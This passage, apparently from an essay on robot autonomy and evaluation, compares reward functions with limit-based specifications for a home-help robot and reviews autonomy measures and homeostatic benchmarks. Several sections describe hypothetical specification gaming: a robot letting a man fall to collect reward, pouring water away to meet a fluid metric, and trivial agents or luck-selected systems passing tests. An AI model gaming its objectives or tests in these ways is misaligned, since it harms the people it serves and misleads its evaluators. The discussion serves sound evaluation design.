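Rafiee and Sutton also ask what would make action and perception more inseparable in one system than in another. A tester could replace the live sensor readings with a recording from an earlier run. A robot that perceives by moving should then do much worse, because its movements no longer change what it senses. But a thermostat would fail this test too, so a large drop in performance shows that a system depends on feedback, not that it is skilled.

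### The robot's job as a reward

The home-help robot should make sure the man drinks enough, keep the floor clear so that he doesn't trip, and come quickly if he falls. A designer might begin with a reward of +1 for every drink it brings, +1 for every object it picks up and +20 for reaching him within two minutes of a fall.

This robot gains from bringing a thirtieth drink, and from dropping a book and picking it up again. It also has no reason to remove a loose rug, since it can earn 20 points each time the man falls. The designer could stop rewarding drinks after the eighth, reward each hour that the floor stays clear and penalise falls. But the robot might then prevent falls by bringing the man everything he wants so that he never gets up, and he would gradually lose the strength to walk.

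The reward leaves out what the man does for himself. A designer who thought of this could add a term for it, but that term might have unexpected side effects.

### The same job as limits

The designer could instead list the variables that matter, the limits for each and how quickly the robot must correct a breach.

| Variable | Limits | Time allowed for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid the man has drunk in the past 24 hours | 1.5 to 2.5 litres | 4 hours |
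| Objects on the floor where he walks | At most 1 | 20 minutes |
| Steps he has walked in the past 24 hours | At least 1,000 | 2 days |
| The robot's battery charge | At least 20% | 1 hour |
| Times the robot has interrupted him in the past hour | At most 3 | 1 hour |

Some requirements concern the coupling itself, meaning how the robot and its user interact. The robot must stop within a second when the user tells it to, must not take over a task the user has started, and must stay within the limit on interruptions.

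Recovery times matter because the limits alone do not distinguish a floor that is cluttered for five minutes from one that is cluttered all night. Testers can also measure recovery times.

On this version, a thirtieth drink would breach the upper limit for fluid, and doing everything for the man would leave him below the minimum number of steps. But the list gives the robot no reason to improve anything already within its limits, for example by bringing the tea he likes instead of lukewarm water. It also leaves out hazards the designer did not think of, such as a gas ring left on. And if the robot measures how much he drinks by counting empty glasses, it could meet the minimum for fluid by pouring the water away.

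Several people would help set the limits. A doctor might lower the fluid range for a man with heart failure, the manufacturer would know how much charge the robot needs, and the man should decide how often it may interrupt him. His daughter might want it to check on him more often than he would like. Such disagreements are easier to see in a list of limits than in the weights of a reward function.

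Limits can also conflict. Suppose the man has drunk only 1.2 litres, the robot has already interrupted him three times in the past hour and its battery is at 19%. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) describes a proposal by Peter Vamplew and colleagues to satisfy safety goals up to set thresholds before pursuing performance goals. A designer could rank the safety goals in the same way and put the battery above the drinks, since a robot with a flat battery can't bring water. But if an ageing battery never charged beyond 19%, the robot would stay on its charger permanently and never bring the man a drink.

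Pihlakas suggests treating many safety goals as *soft constraints*, whose weight grows exponentially with the deviation. Suppose the penalty is 1 for the first step beyond a limit and doubles with each further step. The penalty is then 1 for a battery one step too low and 4 for a fluid intake three steps too low, so the robot brings the water. This is sensible, but the robot is again minimising a single number, and the designer still has to decide how to trade one need off against another.

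### The specification dilemma

The more of the robot's standards a designer specifies, the less they are the robot's own. Every norm in the list above came from the doctor, the manufacturer or the man. If the designer instead arranged only for some self-sustaining pattern of activity to form, the resulting norm might belong to the robot, or at least to its habit, but that habit could be useless, such as circling the sofa.

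Letting the robot adjust its limits is a possible compromise, but it leaves the designer with the same dilemma about how those limits may change. De Loor and colleagues argue that a system must be able to regulate its own regulation, because the demands on it will change. In a heatwave, for example, the robot might raise the minimum fluid intake to 2 litres. But a robot that can raise a limit to protect the man can also lower it when it is hard to meet. The designer would therefore want to specify how far each limit may move and on what evidence. De Loor and colleagues describe the hard problem of enactive AI in related terms, as finding concrete rules that define which modifications preserve a system. If an engineer writes those rules, the system follows the engineer's idea of what counts as preserving it.

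The dilemma need not worry someone buying a home-help robot, since the doctor's limits are exactly what they want. It is more serious for a scientist modelling how norms arise in living things, because a model with the norms programmed in would not explain them. It is most serious for anyone who wants a robot to have its own norms and also wants a guarantee that they will be the right ones.

### Recovery from unforeseen disturbances

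To test a system against specified limits and recovery times, a tester can push it outside the limits and see whether it returns. The most informative disturbances are ones that neither the designer nor the training prepared it for, as in the inverted-vision experiment. A tester could swap two of the home-help robot's sensors, weaken a motor or rearrange the furniture, then record how often the robot recovers, how long it takes and how far the variables drift in the meantime. Reversing the change would show whether the robot had kept its old skills.

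Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, used reward to train agents to match a repeating sequence of symbols (2, 1, 1). The sequence was sometimes hidden, so the agents needed memory to continue it. When the researchers changed the sequence to 2, 2, 2, most of the agents copied it perfectly while it was visible but went back to the old one when it was hidden, which would make only one in three of their hidden answers correct. These agents were clearly reproducing a pattern they had already learned, but the test did not examine whether further training would have corrected the mistake.

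A program that always answered 2 would get a third of the original sequence right and all of the new one, so it would appear to adapt well to the disturbance. Testers can guard against such flukes by using many different disturbances and requiring good performance before each one. They also need to keep inventing new disturbances, because developers can train for the ones they know about.

### Mapping the states from which a system survives

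A broader test is to start the system in many states and record those from which it survives. The viability kernel is the set of states from which survival is possible. A particular controller usually keeps the system alive from only part of this set, and the size of that part is a natural score for the controller.

The earlier energy store example is small enough to map completely. The store holds between 1 and 10 units, the food is between 0 and 9 steps away, and the system survives only if it sets off with more units than there are steps to the food. Of the 100 possible starting states, 55 are in the kernel. A system that sets off when its store falls to 4 units, or at once if it starts with less, survives from 34 of these. If it set off at 7 units instead, it would survive from 49.

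Larger systems are much harder to map. Six variables with ten levels each have a million combinations, and it would be unethical to make an elderly man fall to test a robot's response. Most testing would have to take place in simulation, and the map would be only as reliable as the simulation.

A stone would do very well on this test because it survives from almost any state without doing anything. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, gives a way to exclude it. They run a system and its environment forward from their actual starting conditions, then again after scrambling the system's information about its environment. The difference in viability between the two runs is the value of that information to the system, which is zero for a stone.

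Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and an animal has enough energy to visit only one. If it knows where the food is, it always survives, but if that information is scrambled, it survives only half the time. The animal might also have 1,000 bits of information about other things around it, so that only one of its 1,001 bits helps it stay alive. A tester could find out which part matters by scrambling different parts of the information separately.

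This test fits the enactive view of norms better than most. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that researchers often start with a goal assigned from outside, such as maximising a utility function, whereas here the standard is the system's own viability. But a program would also pass if all it did was check whether a bit in its memory matched a switch on the wall, and shut itself down if they differed, because scrambling that bit would halve its chance of survival.

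### Measuring autonomy and who drives whom

Other measures ask how far a system determines what it does next. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed one in a working paper, which they later published as *Autonomy* (2008). If S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment and *n* is the time step, their measure is

A = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …)

This is how much the system's present state helps an observer to predict its next state when the observer already knows the history of the environment. It works well if the system cannot influence the environment. If the system fully controls the environment, that history is largely the system's own doing, so Ay and colleagues leave it out:

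A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ)

*Transfer entropy* measures influence from outside:

T = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Eₙ | Sₙ)

This measures how much the environment helps an observer who already knows the system's present state to predict its next one. Swapping S and E gives the system's influence on the environment, and comparing the two suggests which has more influence on the other.

The table applies these measures to three lights. Someone presses the button at random on half of the steps, and A accounts for only the environment's current state.

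| Device | A* | A | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light that blinks on and off by itself | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Lamp that changes each time someone presses a button | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Lamp that is on only while someone presses a button | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The measures give different results for the middle lamp because its next state depends on its present state and the button together, and neither alone helps predict it. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) calls such cases complementary, or synergistic. Ay and colleagues recognise the underlying problem of how to attribute control when a system and its environment jointly produce an effect. Interactional asymmetry raised the same problem.

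Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared many such measures on 97 simulated agents that had evolved to follow a path marked with turn signals. Each signal had a fixed meaning for some agents, but for others the meanings changed from one trial to the next, so those agents had to find out which signal meant left and remember it. A version of A was close to zero for the agents with fixed signals and about 1 bit for the others. It varied little among agents with the same task, despite their very different internal wiring. The measure therefore seemed to reflect the task's demands more than the agent's inner workings.

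Albantakis also used *causal* measures, which require putting an agent into every possible state instead of only observing those it enters. The causal version of A varied widely between agents with the same task, and Albantakis concludes that two systems can behave identically but differ in autonomy. This agrees with the enactivist view that a system's organisation matters as well as its behaviour. But the method is practical only for very small systems, because the number of possible states grows from 16 for four on-off neurons to about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

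An agent's autonomy can fall as its performance improves. In another of Ingel and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to collect food that appeared in the corners of a grid, and both autonomy measures fell as the agents approached the best policy. When chasing the food was always worthwhile, its location came to determine where the agents went. But in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Anil Seth found that evolutionary adaptation made simulated agents in a predation model more autonomous. Seth measured how much an agent's own past helps to predict its future, beyond what its environment's past can predict. The results probably differ more because of the tasks than the choice of statistics, since Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that two of the main approaches are equivalent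 for variables that follow a bell curve.

A clock can easily outscore all these agents. A clock that counts through 1,024 states and starts again scores 10 bits on both A and A*, because its present state completely determines its next one and nothing outside affects it. It needs only memory to do this, and Bertschinger (2009), in *Autonomy*, found a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Lengthening the environmental history in A creates a different problem. If the home-help robot remembers where the man left his glasses, an observer who knows the full history of the house can work out what the robot remembers, so this memory adds nothing to the score. Albantakis warns that with a long enough history, A may capture only random noise inside the system.

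The tester's choices also affect the result. *Quantifying Mechanical Intelligence in Legged Robots with Information Theory* (2026) obtains a finite figure for the robots it studies only after assuming how likely different environments are and how finely to measure the robot's state. If a tester records which of eight rooms the home-help robot is in, its location can contribute at most 3 bits. Dividing the same house into 64 squares raises that maximum to 6 bits for the same robot.

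Transfer entropy could still help testers check whether the home-help robot is controlling the man. If his actions increasingly follow the robot's while the robot responds less and less to his, the change should be investigated. One-way influence can be welcome, though, as with an alarm clock, which affects a sleeper without responding to him. A common cause can also look like influence. If the robot reacts to the doorbell a second before the man does, it will appear to be making him go to the door. A tester could check by having the robot sometimes ignore the bell and seeing whether he still goes.

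### Gridworlds with needs

Pihlakas's benchmarks test regulation more directly. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid and senses its surroundings and its own level of food, and sometimes drink. In the homeostatic tasks, it loses points whenever a level is too low or too high. Pihlakas trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each with three types of network, for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. He then tested them on new layouts for 400 steps at a time. He also gave the language model GPT-4o mini one practice run and one test run, and showed it the rewards only during practice. An agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules gave rough lower and upper bounds on performance.

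| Task | Random agent | Best reward-trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food level in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink levels in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Eat without using up food that regrows | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |

Reward-trained agents became almost perfect at eating as much as possible, but did no better than chance at keeping a level in range. Even when the layout never changed, the best score for the food level was only −72.91, so unfamiliar maps were not the main reason for the failure.

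Reward can express the task, and the hand-written rules show that a good solution exists, so the failure lies in what these algorithms learned from the reward with this amount of training. This makes the result weaker evidence against reward than it looks. The rules are also not a fair comparison, since Pihlakas wrote the solution into them. A single test of GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, is weak evidence about current models.

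A trivial system can win the benchmark with regrowing food. Food regrows more slowly when little remains, and does not regrow at all if it runs out. The random agent does nothing to conserve food, but it got the best score because it took so long to find any that the food had time to spread across the map. Pihlakas expects the combination of several objectives and diminishing returns to prevent agents from gaming his benchmarks. That may hold for the tasks with several needs, but this one scores only the food eaten.

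Averages can also hide dangerous failures. Pihlakas saw agents that did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. Suppose one home-help robot scores 10 in 95% of homes and −90 in the rest, while another scores 4 everywhere. The first has the higher average, 5 compared with 4, but few people would choose it to help a relative.

### When the test becomes a target

Any of these scores could become a new quantity to maximise, as empowerment did. Ingel and colleagues suggest using their measures as rewards within the agent, and report that other researchers have already rewarded agents for the information they share with their environment. A home-help robot trained to increase its mutual influence with the man might score highly on coupling by interrupting him constantly and reacting to his every movement, which would make him miserable.

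Keeping a score out of training prevents the learning algorithm from exploiting it, but developers can still exploit it when they choose among finished systems. Suppose a bad robot has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a company builds 20 bad robots, tests them all and selects one that passes, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that it will end up with a bad robot that passed, even though none of them was trained on the test.

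As a precaution, an outside tester could choose new disturbances for each robot and limit the number of attempts. Using the score only to pass or fail robots, not to rank them, would remove the incentive to keep raising it, but not the incentive to pass by luck. A tester who also examined how the system works could identify a clock or a stone at once. De Loor and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Marieke Rohde and John Stewart that people's judgements about autonomy are more stable when they know the mechanism behind a behaviour than when they only observe the behaviour.

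Johnson argues that benchmarks help shape what they appear to measure, and recommends evaluating how behaviour unfolds over time and responds to disturbances. A record of the man's week with the robot would be harder to fake than a single number. But a company deciding whether to sell the robot must still turn that record into a yes or no, and developers will learn what tends to produce a yes.

### A fair comparison at equal cost

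To find out whether regulation works better than reward, researchers would have to compare systems that differ in little else. Both should have the same body, sensors, network size, computing budget and design time. The reward-trained agent must also be able to sense its internal variables, and its reward must penalise letting them leave their limits. Otherwise the regulating system might do better only because it had better information or a better description of the task, which is the kind of flaw Hadfi's maze comparison had.

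The reward-trained agent should also be able to keep learning after deployment. If researchers compared Di Paolo's light-seeking robot, whose connections could keep changing, with an agent whose training had ended, they would be testing whether continued adaptation helps, which hardly anyone doubts. To separate that question from whether regulation can replace reward maximisation, they could test a regulating system and a reward-trained one, each with and without continued adaptation.

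An independent group should choose the disturbances after both designs are final. Testing also needs many runs, because a system that fails badly in 5% of runs has a 95% chance of passing a single one. It takes 59 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. Researchers should therefore report the worst runs and the proportion of failures as well as the average.

The evidence would favour regulation if the regulating system did the ordinary job as well as the reward-trained agent but recovered faster or from more kinds of disturbance. It would also have to lose this advantage when researchers disabled its regulating mechanism. The advantage would need to persist in larger systems, because the robots that have recovered so far had only a handful of neurons. If the reward-trained agent did just as well once it could sense the same variables and keep learning, engineers would have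 no practical reason to give up reward.
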